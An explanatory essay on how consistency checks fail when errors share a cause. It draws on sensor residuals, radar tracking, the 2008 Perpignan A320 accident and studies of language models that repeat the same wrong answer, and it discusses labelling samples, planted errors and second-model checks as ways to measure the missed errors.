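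Laboratories recheck a flagged result by taking a new sample. Ford reports that the alarm persisted for 69.4% of the new samples. In those cases, the patient's condition may have changed, or the earlier result used for comparison may have been wrong. Likewise, if a language model's new answer conflicts with a stored one, both are worth testing again.

Asking a system again doesn't help if it can't give the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a driving system whose training categories don't include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the system won't classify it correctly on a second try, so they advise against a response that depends on a better prediction. The car could instead slow down without identifying the object.

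Another option is to withhold the answer. In the example with 10,000 answers, withholding all 675 flagged ones would lower the error rate among the rest from 5% to 3.2%. But users would lose 475 right answers, and 300 wrong ones would still reach them. Withholding makes sense when a wrong answer is much worse than none, as with a question about a medicine dose.

Having a person review each flagged answer can recover those 475 right answers, but at five minutes each, 675 alarms would take about 56 hours. The reviewer also needs a way to find out the truth. For swapped blood samples, Sürmeli and colleagues suggest asking the patient's doctor whether a sudden change makes sense, testing the blood group or taking another sample. A blood group that doesn't match the patient's record is strong evidence of a swap, but a match proves much less because many people share the same blood group.

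An outside source is most useful if it doesn't share the system's weaknesses. For a language model, this could be a database or an official document. In Bruvik and colleagues' landing system, the software calculates a limit that the position error is very unlikely to exceed, even if a fault has gone undetected. If this limit is larger than the error the aircraft can safely tolerate, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew uses other instruments.

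## Errors that agree with one another

A satellite receiver can identify one faulty signal among six because that signal conflicts with the other five. But if a single cause distorts several outputs in matching ways, they still agree, and comparing them does not reveal the error. This happens with thermometers, aircraft sensors and language models, and it limits what any consistency check can find.

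### Errors that leave no residual

Suppose an engineer wants to know some quantities, listed in $x$, and has a list of measurements $z$. The matrix $H$ converts the true quantities into what perfect sensors would report, and $e$ contains the sensors' errors:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

When there are more measurements than unknowns, usually no value of $x$ fits all the measurements exactly. The least-squares estimate $\hat{x}$ minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches. The mismatches at this estimate, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, are the residual, and a check raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

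Any error can be split into two parts:

$$e = Hc + u.$$

Here $Hc$ is the part that a change of $c$ in the true quantities would have produced. The remainder, $u$, is at right angles to everything that such a change could produce, so $H^\top u = 0$. The measurements are then $z = H(x + c) + u$, and solving for the estimate gives

$$\hat{x} = x + c, \qquad r = u.$$

The estimate is wrong by $c$, but the residual contains only $u$. If $e = Hc$ exactly, the residual is zero however large $c$ is.

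Three thermometers in one room show how this works. There is one unknown, the temperature, and the least-squares estimate is the average reading. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and any faulty thermometer reads five degrees high:

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20, 20 | 21.7 | 3.3, −1.7, −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 25, 25, 20 | 23.3 | 1.7, 1.7, −3.3 | 3.3 |
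| 25, 25, 25 | 25.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5.0 |

If one of three thermometers is faulty, the largest residual correctly identifies it. If two are faulty in the same way, the residuals are the same size overall, but the largest one belongs to the only thermometer that works. If all three are faulty in the same way, the estimate is at its worst and the residuals show no sign of a problem.

Thermometers can easily agree on a wrong temperature when their errors share a cause. They might all hang above the same radiator, or the factory might have calibrated the whole batch against a faulty reference. In the second case, more thermometers from that batch would also read 25.

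Errors that are only partly shared can also make an average look more accurate than it is. Suppose the errors of three thermometers each have a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.9. The readings will usually be close together, with an average sample variance of only 0.1. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would estimate from this spread that the variance of the average reading is about 0.033. The true variance is 0.93, about 28 times as large, because the shared part of the error makes the average less accurate without spreading the readings out.

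A hidden error can be harmless if it affects only a quantity that nobody needs. If the measured distance to every satellite is 30 metres too long, a GPS receiver's calculation absorbs the extra distance into its estimate of the receiver's clock error. The residual is zero and the clock estimate is wrong by a tenth of a microsecond, but the position is right.

The same reasoning applies to outputs that aren't numbers. A consistency check passes any set of outputs that could all be correct together, even if they aren't correct in the real world. It therefore misses any error that changes all the compared outputs the way a real change in the answer would. The size or direction of the error can differ between outputs. If a forecaster overrates an event by ten points and underrates its opposite by ten points, the two forecasts still add up to 100%. A route planner whose map lacks a new bridge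 gives the same distance in both directions, and the parts of each route add up to the whole, because all its answers are correct for the old map.

### Drift inside the gate

A tracker's gate rejects sudden jumps, but a fault that grows slowly can stay inside it at every step. Suppose a radar follows an anchored ship, and the tracker assumes the ship stays roughly in place. Each second the tracker moves its estimate halfway to the new measurement, and the innovation has an expected variance of 4 square metres. Then the radar's mount comes loose and begins to turn, which shifts the measured position another 20 centimetres east every second.

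The gap between measurement and prediction grows by 20 centimetres a second, while each update removes half of it, so it settles at 40 centimetres. This adds $0.4^2/4 = 0.04$ to the normalised innovation squared, compared with a 95% threshold of 3.84. With ordinary noise added, the gate rejects about 5.5% of measurements instead of 5%. After ten minutes, the tracker puts the ship about 120 metres from its real position, whereas a single jump of that size would have added 3,600.

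Engineers could still notice this drift by averaging the innovations, since the average should be close to zero. After 600 measurements it would be about 40 centimetres, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 16. But if the tracker also estimates velocity, this test fails too. The estimated velocity soon reaches 20 centimetres a second eastward, the predictions catch up with the measurements, and the innovations again average zero. In the notation above, the drift has the form $Hc$, where $c$ is a change in the ship's velocity. Only someone who knows that the ship is at anchor can tell that the track is wrong.

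Any check that compares each output only with the one before it can miss an error that grows slowly. Suppose a hospital's creatinine readings rise by 1% a week because an instrument is slowly failing. After 20 weeks they are 22% too high. But a patient tested every week would show changes of about 1%, far below the 14.8% limit a delta check might use.

### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the plane's systems before the airline returned it at the end of a lease. Water had frozen inside two of the plane's three angle-of-attack sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, whose account follows the French investigators' final report.

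These sensors measure the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. An A320's computers normally prevent this by keeping the angle below a safe limit, whatever the pilot does with the controls.

According to the investigators' findings, quoted in James Albright's analysis of the accident, workers rinsed dust off the plane three days before the flight without covering the sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. Soon after the plane reached about 32,000 feet, both sensors froze within roughly two minutes of each other and stuck at nearly the same angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both angles were normal for cruising, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

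About 40 minutes later, the crew tested the stall protection by slowing down and waiting for the computers to intervene. The protection could not work because two sensors were still reporting a cruising angle. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also wrong. The computers calculated these speeds from the airspeed and the angle of attack, so with the angle frozen, the minimum speeds fell in direct proportion to the airspeed, and the plane could never slow down enough to reach them. If the displayed limit was 70% of the current speed, for example, it would be 140 knots when the plane was flying at 200 knots and 70 knots at 100.

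The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning when the plane had slowed to 99 knots at about 2,900 feet. The recordings end 62 seconds later. The frozen sensors were only one cause of the crash. The Airbus manual specified doing this test at about 14,000 feet, where the crew would have had far more time to recover. The crew also never corrected the tail's horizontal stabilizer, which the automatic trim had moved to its full nose-up position as the plane slowed.

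One comparison did reveal the fault. The plane's computers estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors affected only the first estimate, so the two diverged. A message appeared telling the crew to check the weight, but nobody noticed it.

In a similar incident in 2014, the computers on an Airbus A321 rejected the sensor that was working. According to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, sensor 1 began to report a constant 4.2 degrees during the climb from Bilbao, and sensor 2 had also frozen. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes how a flight-control computer discarded the third sensor's data because they differed from the other two sensors' data. This is the case in the second row of the thermometer table, where two matching faults make the working instrument look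 faulty.

Frozen sensors had kept the stall protection from acting at Perpignan, but in 2014 frozen sensors activated it when it wasn't needed, and the plane descended for about a minute. The pilot had to hold the control stick two-thirds of the way back to stop the descent and fly level. Switching off one of the units that used a frozen sensor turned the protection off.

EASA's *Navigation*, a directive from the European aviation regulator, requires replacement sensors because two sensors were blocked during an A321's climb. To improve the check itself, a US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to fit flight-control computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Comparing a sensor's readings over time could in principle detect such a blockage, because a working sensor's reading must change as a plane slows from 300 knots to 100,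 whatever the other sensors show.

### When a language model repeats its mistake

When someone asks a language model the same question 15 times, every answer comes from the same network with the same training. If the first answer is wrong, whatever caused the error may well affect the rest.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects error detection. They recorded the model's most likely answer to each question, then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

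Under this definition, a higher temperature or more samples would move some errors from the consistent group to the inconsistent one. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time would repeat it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that gives it 99% of the time.

They then tested several detectors on four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, using trivia questions and science questions. Each detector had to separate right answers from self-consistent errors in one test and from inconsistent errors in another. These are the average AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set:

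| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Of the three methods that need no labels, it was the best at finding inconsistent errors. But on self-consistent errors its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so it was usually worse than guessing.

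The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees this result. If all the samples agree, the entropy is about zero, the least suspicious score possible. A right answer can tie with that score or look more suspicious, but can hardly look less so. If 90% of right answers also had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.45.

The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare repeated answers and could have done equally well on both kinds of error. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors. A model tends to assign high probability to an answer it always repeats, and it often confirms that answer when asked. The trained classifier did best but needs labelled answers. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

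Among nine tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

If this trend continues, consistency checks will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 900 inconsistent errors and 300 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 300 of each. A check that caught every inconsistent error would have a recall of 75% on the small model and 50% on the larger one, even though the larger model makes half as many errors in total.

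The count of self-consistent errors could stay steady even if the larger models make different mistakes from the small ones. The larger models may correct some of the small models' self-consistent errors while consistently giving wrong answers to questions the small models answered inconsistently. Tan and colleagues' totals don't show whether this happened.

### How many errors get through

Zhang and colleagues tested much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. At an alarm level of 0.8, the check missed 1,213 wrong answers, or 60% of them. In 942 of those cases (77.7%), the model gave the same wrong answer to the original question and all three altered versions.

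If errors occurred independently in each version at the overall rate of 8.7%, four wrong answers to the same question would occur in about one of the 23,170 cases, and they wouldn't always match. The real number is hundreds of times higher, so the errors depend heavily on the question.

Zhang and colleagues report that changing the alarm level makes little difference. Unflagged wrong answers made up 7.2% of all cases at a level of 0.5 and 5.05% at a level of 1. They conclude that most of these errors are not borderline cases. This is right, but the flat part of the curve comes partly from the scoring formula. For multiple-choice questions, the score is

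$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln n},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers and $n$ is their number. With four answers, only five scores are possible:

| How the four answers split | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Three and one | 0.59 |
| Two and two | 0.50 |
| Two, one and one | 0.25 |
| All different | 0 |

No score falls between 0.59 and 1, so moving the alarm level from 0.6 to 1 can't change which of these answers the check flags. The unflagged errors were 100% identical when the alteration was to shuffle or relabel the answer options, because under the formula a multiple-choice answer can only reach a score of 0.8 if all four answers match.

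At an alarm level of 0.5, the least strict in the range, the check catches about 17% of errors. At the strictest level, where any disagreement raises an alarm, it catches about 42%, so no alarm level would have let it find even half the errors.

The share of errors that got through also varied by question set:

| Questions | Wrong answers | Unflagged | Share unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered Financial Analyst exam, level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
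| Chartered Financial Analyst exam, level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| Chartered Market Technician exam | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA (calculations from financial tables) | 327 | 271 | 83% |

On FinQA, the only set without answer options, 83% of the errors passed the check, although random slips would probably give a different wrong number each time. One possible reason is that the model used the same wrong method throughout. If revenue rises from £80 million to £100 million, the increase is 25%, but a model that divides by the later figure will answer 20% however someone words the question.

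If the answer key is wrong and the model gives the right answer every time, the result counts as a consistent error. Zhang and colleagues chose professional exams because they consider the answers unambiguous, so this effect is probably small there. But even if only 1% of all the labels were wrong, and the model answered those questions correctly and consistently, they would account for about 230 of the 1,213 unflagged errors.

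The total of 23,170 also makes the results look more precise than they are. The cases come from 800 questions (200 in each set), which the researchers altered in up to ten ways and ran in six configurations. A single question that a model always gets wrong can therefore appear dozens of times.

### Low consistency is still a warning

The same data are good evidence for consistency checks. The odds of error were about 0.51 for answers flagged as inconsistent and 0.06 for unflagged ones, a ratio of about eight.

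Discarding the flagged answers would cut the error rate by about a third, because 60% of the errors would remain among 90% of the answers. That would be worthwhile for a user who wants fewer errors, but not for one who needs to know that the remaining answers are correct, because about one in 17 would still be wrong.

Most of the errors are in the unflagged group because it is so large. Even a low error rate produces many errors across 20,792 answers.

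### Different questions produce different errors

How well a consistency check works depends on the kinds of errors a model makes, which can differ greatly between two models with the same accuracy. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions. They changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and recorded how often each model's choice changed.

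The table shows results for two of the models on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and Med-HALT (medical questions). The last column is calculated from the other two and isn't in the paper.

| Model | Questions | Average accuracy | Answer changed at least once | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | at least 45.2% |
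| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | at least 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 43.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 34.4% |

Llama 3's results on Med-HALT illustrate how the last column is calculated. The model gave the same answer to every version of the prompt on 69.0% of the questions. Its average accuracy was 34.6%, so it can't have been right every time on more than 34.6% of them. It therefore gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 34.4% of the questions.

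Llama 2 and Llama 3 were equally accurate on Med-HALT, but Llama 2 changed its answer on most questions, which would give a consistency check many chances to flag its errors. Llama 3's answers were more stable, and the check would miss over half of its errors.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that errors on TruthfulQA are mostly persistent, while Med-HALT has many more random ones. That fits the purpose of TruthfulQA, whose designers looked for questions that people often get wrong. But Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the worked examples before each question for TruthfulQA, and the answer options for Med-HALT. Some models prefer options in certain positions, so shuffling the options may simply be a tougher test of consistency. The comparison between the two Llama models on Med-HALT avoids this problem because both were tested with shuffled answer options.

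They also tested whether the scores from four simple detection methods, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, reflect an answer's correctness or its consistency. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each method's scores for right and wrong answers, and separately for consistent and inconsistent answers. They then tested whether each pair of averages differed reliably across the models. Three sets of questions and four methods gave 12 comparisons of each kind. Scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four methods reliably separated right from wrong answers.

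The paper summarizes this as detecting consistency instead of correctness. That is a slight overstatement, since half of the comparisons showed a difference between right and wrong answers. Averages can also hide useful information about individual answers, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge. But the pattern on TruthfulQA is what we should expect if most errors there are repeated misconceptions.

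Consistency matters for right answers too. If a model picks the correct option when the options are in one order and a wrong one when they are in another, Ganesh and colleagues count its answer as random, even when the standard version of the test marks it correct. On this stricter count, the models reliably answered fewer questions than their accuracy suggested.

### Are more consistent models more reliable?

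*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a case in which someone without labels would have chosen badly by picking the model that contradicted itself least.

In one study, ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each had to produce something with a particular property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the models had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the new question. They often failed to choose "none of the above". In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of a concept, listed the concept's attributes, and then denied that the example had all of them.

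The researchers scored consistency so that 0 was the level expected by chance and 1 was perfect agreement. Across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, such as triage, they compared these scores with how often the model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed as real clinical errors. After they adjusted for accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, models with higher consistency repeated more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

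This evidence is much weaker than 440 pairs would suggest. The link between consistency and mistakes appears only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it handled more consistently were not significantly more prone to mistakes ($p = 0.66$). The result rests mainly on differences between ten models, and the $p$-value after accounting for this was 0.036. Removing the test of whether a model will approve a correct answer with an incomplete explanation, one of 12 consistency tests, also weakened the link substantially.

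The study was observational, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Another possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown. In many of the tests, a model looks consistent if it approves its own output, and the same habit could stop it from detecting that its medical advice leaves out a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. The choice of mistakes could also affect the results. If researchers had collected most of them from particular models, those models would probably do worst.

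Paleka and colleagues found the opposite in forecasting, where models with more consistent probabilities usually made more accurate forecasts, although the comparison covered at most 16 forecasters. Together, the two studies suggest that consistency can't be used to rank models by reliability on a new task unless someone has checked the connection on that task.

### Where consistent errors come from

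Investigators at Perpignan traced the matching errors to water from the same rinse, which froze in both sensors. The causes of matching errors in language models are mostly conjecture.

The leading suggestion is that models learn false statements that are common in their training text. If thousands of web pages repeat that people use only 10% of their brains, a model may learn the myth as firmly as a fact. Tan and colleagues list this and biases from later training as possible causes, but say the causes need more study. Ganesh and colleagues also mention outdated information and unreliable sources. The high rate of persistent errors on TruthfulQA supports the misconception theory only indirectly, since nobody traced those errors to particular training documents.

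Misconceptions could also explain why self-consistent errors don't decline in larger models. A larger model can store more facts, which should reduce guessing, but it can also store more misconceptions. Extra capacity wouldn't by itself make it less likely to reproduce a false statement that most of its sources repeat. Tan and colleagues' counts fit this explanation but don't test it.

Other consistent errors probably don't involve false facts. A model may apply the wrong formula to every version of a financial question, or read an ambiguous question differently from the person who wrote the answer key. Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers, which may teach it to repeat its mistakes.

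The evidence is firmer for errors that come from documents. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages that a search program had selected for each question. This corrected many errors, but it also turned some persistent errors into random ones. The search program often selected different passages when a question's wording changed, and this happened most for the questions with random answers. An unstable wrong answer is no better for a user than a stable one, but a consistency check might catch the unstable one.

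Controlled experiments could test these explanations. Researchers could train copies of a small model on the same text, then add a false statement about an invented person to the training text of some copies. They would vary how often the statement appears. If common misconceptions cause consistent errors, the copies trained on the statement more often should repeat it across more rewordings of a question. Tan and colleagues propose controlled experiments on the causes of these errors as future work.

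## Measuring and reducing what the checks miss

Consistency checks don't detect consistent errors, so anyone relying on a check needs another way to find out how many there are. Estimating the number from how often models agree takes no labels, but it requires an assumption about how the models' errors are related, and consistent errors are the ones most likely to violate that assumption.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

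Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions and agree on 90% of them. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is wrong about 5% of the time. But they would also agree on 90% if each were wrong 35% of the time, with both wrong on the same 30% of questions and each wrong on a further 5% that the other gets right.

On yes-or-no questions, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each has an error rate of $e$, they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions and both are wrong on a share $s$, then

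$$e = \frac{d}{2} + s.$$

Comparing the answers gives $d$ but not $s$. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) has a version for models with different error rates, in which the first model's accuracy equals the agreement rate plus the second model's error rate, minus $2s$. In the example with shared errors, this is 90% + 35% − 60% = 65%. The agreement rate equals the first model's accuracy only when exactly half of the second model's errors are shared, and checking this requires labels.

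With three models, independence is enough to work out each one's error rate separately. If $a_{12}$ is the share of yes-or-no questions on which models 1 and 2 agree, then

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, models 1 and 3 agree 66%, and models 2 and 3 agree 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so model 1 has an error rate of 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for model 2 and 30% for model 3. We must also assume that the models do better than guessing, because reversing every answer would leave the agreement rates unchanged. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a similar pattern in the covariances between many classifiers' predictions.

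A third model doesn't help if it also makes the errors the first two share. If all three are wrong on the same 30% of questions and each is also wrong on a different 5%, every pair agrees 90% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 5.3% for each model, though the true rate is 35%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they evaluate two medical tests without a perfect test to compare them with. The Hui-Walter method uses both tests on two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, and the six together are enough to solve for six unknowns: each test's false positive and false negative rates, and the rate of disease in each population. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies this method to classifiers, and notes that both it and an earlier method based on agreement rates assume independent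 errors.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical rules to the evidence from agreement, such as the rule that two categories exclude each other. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets, but without labels, no one can tell whether such methods have worked on a new dataset.

### Calibration instead of independence

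Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, relied on a different assumption. They trained the same kind of network several times on the same data and used the rate of disagreement between the copies to estimate their error rate. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the group of networks is calibrated, meaning that when 80% of the networks choose a label, that label is right 80% of the time.

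In a set of photographs where 80% of the networks label each photograph "cat" and 20% label it "dog", two networks picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the photographs. If the group is calibrated, 80% of the photographs show cats. A random network then mislabels 16% of the photographs as cats and 16% as dogs, so its error rate is also 32%. But if only half the photographs show cats, the error rate is 50% and the disagreement rate is still 32%.

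Calibration also rules out consistent errors. If every network labels a photograph "cat", calibration requires that it show a cat. The method can therefore estimate the number of errors only where the networks' unanimous answers are right, or where another miscalibration offsets the unanimous mistakes.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) tested the calibration assumption on 25 image classifiers in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and it was worse still on a dataset that included photographs from a different source. They point out that the argument is circular, because measuring calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error rate directly. Still, the error rate in their tests rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore be a useful guide in practice,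 although calibration doesn't explain why.

### Labelling a sample of unflagged outputs

The most dependable way to measure the errors that the checks miss is to label a random sample of the answers that passed. If 18 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, the estimated error rate among passed answers is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9%. If none are wrong, the rate is probably below 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 right answers in a row only about 5% of the time.

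In Zhang and colleagues' financial data, a sample of 300 unflagged answers would contain 17 or 18 errors on average. They recommend labelling a small sample like this before relying on a consistency check in a new field. They also suggest that users of such checks publish three figures: the error rate among unflagged answers, the share of all errors that went unflagged, and how often an unflagged error was the same wrong answer every time.

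Estimating recall also requires labels for the flagged outputs. Suppose a check flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers find that 400 of those are wrong. If 6% of the other 9,000 are wrong, the check missed about 540 errors, and its recall is 400/940, or 43%. Using the ends of the confidence interval for that 6% gives a recall between about 32% and 54%. Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many labels.

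Several mistakes can spoil the estimate:

- **Choosing the sample by eye.** Reviewers who pick answers that look odd will find too many errors, and those who pick answers that are easy to check will probably find too few.
- **Counting rewordings as separate questions.** Ten versions of 30 questions are 300 answers, but if a model is always right or always wrong on all ten, they carry only as much information as 30.
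- **Mixing very different tasks.** In Zhang and colleagues' data, unflagged errors made up 3.8% of all cases on the easiest exam and 7.5% on calculations from financial tables. A separate sample for each task would reveal this difference.
- **Trusting the reviewers too much.** If reviewers recognize only 80% of errors, finding 18 suggests that there were 22 or 23.

Using another language model as the reviewer saves money but brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this by marking models' multiple-choice answers against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones. A judge that gets a question wrong gives credit to models that made the same mistake and marks correct answers wrong. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated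 more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues advise using labelled data to correct for this separately for each pair of judge and model.

### Planting errors

Another approach is to put known errors into the data and count how many the check flags. Researchers have done this by swapping results between blood samples and by changing object classes in a detector's output. This takes little work because whoever plants an error already knows which output is wrong.

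Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Changing one answer and leaving the related answers alone creates a conflict, but the cause of a natural error may affect all the related answers in the same way. For example, if someone changes one correct answer about Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney, it will disagree with the model's other answers, but a model that has the capital wrong may output "Sydney" every time.

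The results for SAC3, the rewording check, fit this concern. It was much better at catching wrong answers its researchers had written than those GPT-3.5 had produced, although the two sets of answers were to different questions.

Planted errors can give a wrong estimate of how many natural ones remain if the check catches the two kinds at different rates. Suppose a check flags 80 of 100 planted errors and also flags 40 natural ones. If it catches natural errors at the same 80% rate, there were 50 of them and it missed 10. If it catches only 40% of natural errors, there were 100 and it missed 60.

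Testers can make planted errors more realistic by introducing a cause of error instead of editing the outputs directly. For a model that answers questions from documents, they can put a false date in a document and then ask about it in several ways. For a video detector, they can erase a cyclist from every frame instead of one. For a radar tracker, they can stretch every measured distance by 2% instead of moving a single measurement. A consistency check will probably miss more of these errors, and testers will learn which kinds it misses. But this method covers only causes the testers have thought of, so it doesn't replace labelling a random sample.

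### Choosing a check that the error would fail

Once a sample has revealed a type of consistent error, testers can look for a relation that the error breaks. For example, a speedometer that reads 10% high passes every test of smoothness, because its readings change gradually when the car's speed does, but it fails when compared with a known distance. If a car takes six minutes to drive between two markers 10 kilometres apart, its average speed is 100 kilometres an hour. The speedometer will show an average of 110, which would put the markers 11 kilometres apart.

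The distance has to come from a source that doesn't share the speedometer's fault. Many cars calculate both speed and distance by counting wheel turns. If the software has the wrong tyre size, the distance counter will also show 11 kilometres and agree with the speedometer.

A tester can check in advance whether a relation would expose a suspected error. The method is to start with correct outputs, apply the error to all of them, and see whether the relation still holds. Here are three examples:

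| Suspected error | A check it passes | A check it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every speed reads 10% high | Speed changes smoothly | Speed multiplied by time equals a known distance |
| Every measured distance is 5 metres too long | The distance is the same in both directions | Two halves of a route add up to the whole |
| A model divides an increase by the later figure | Rewording the question gives the same answer | Applying the percentage to the earlier figure gives the later one |

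In the second row, two 50-metre halves would each read 55 metres, for a total of 110, but the whole route would read 105. In the third, a model might calculate the rise in revenue from £80 million to £100 million as 20%. If it is then asked what £80 million becomes after a 20% rise, the correct answer is £96 million, which conflicts with the £100 million in the first question. If the model makes a matching mistake in the second calculation, the check will miss the error.

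Some errors leave a model's outputs consistent with each other, so finding them takes outside evidence. A tester can run a program the model wrote, look up a company's accounts, or remeasure an object that a camera system has measured. Additional sources help only if they are independent. Three news sites that copied the same press release count as one source, and a model may have learned its mistake from the encyclopaedia article used to check it.

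Outside checks are usually too expensive to run on every output. One option is to use them on all answers where an error would have serious consequences, and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample also measures the error rate among unflagged answers.

### Asking a second model

Comparing answers with a second language model is cheaper than gathering most outside evidence. The comparison can expose an error that the first model makes consistently if the second model answers correctly or makes a different mistake.

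Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested how much a second model improves error detection. They first used labels to train a small network to predict errors from how well ten answers by the same model agreed with one another. The network did little better than the best existing methods, which suggests that comparing a model's answers to the same question has little room left to improve. Adding answers from a second model, Llama 3 70B, raised the AUROC by an average of about 0.1 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker second model could help.

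A cheaper version queries the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. It flags very inconsistent answers immediately and accepts very consistent ones. On average, sending 40% to 49% of questions to the second model kept 70% of the improvement, and sending 72% to 87% kept 95%. The thresholds came from 400 labelled questions.

This saving makes consistent errors harder to catch, because the most consistent answers never reach the second model. A user could also send it a random share of those answers. Xue and colleagues report AUROC over all errors, so their results don't show how many consistent errors this extra check would catch.

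The benefit depends on how often the second model makes the same mistake, and the evidence conflicts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer every time. They used this difference to improve a classifier that detects errors from a model's internal activity. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another classifier on the second model's activity, and combined the two scores. This raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, or from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained on one set of questions and tested on another. Both classifiers need labelled answers.

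Zhang and colleagues found much more overlap between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models made consistent errors on 159 of the 4,264 cases they both answered. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 44.9 shared errors expected if the models failed independently, a ratio of about 3.5. The real ratio is probably higher, because the 44.9 appears to cover all shared errors, not just consistent ones. The models shared 282 errors of any kind, 6.3 times as many as expected. If each model made consistent errors on about 5% of these cases, as in the full dataset, then in roughly 70% of the cases where one model made a consistent error, the other did too.

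Several differences could explain the gap between 9.6% and 70%. Tan and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, and the larger one may have known many of the answers. Their questions had no answer options, so many wrong answers were possible. Most of Zhang and colleagues' questions offered a few options, which makes it easier for two models to choose the same wrong one. One hard question can also count many times among the 4,264 cases. Without knowing how often Llama made consistent errors overall, we can't tell whether even 9.6% is more than chance would produce.

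Larger studies suggest that substantial overlap in models' errors is normal. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

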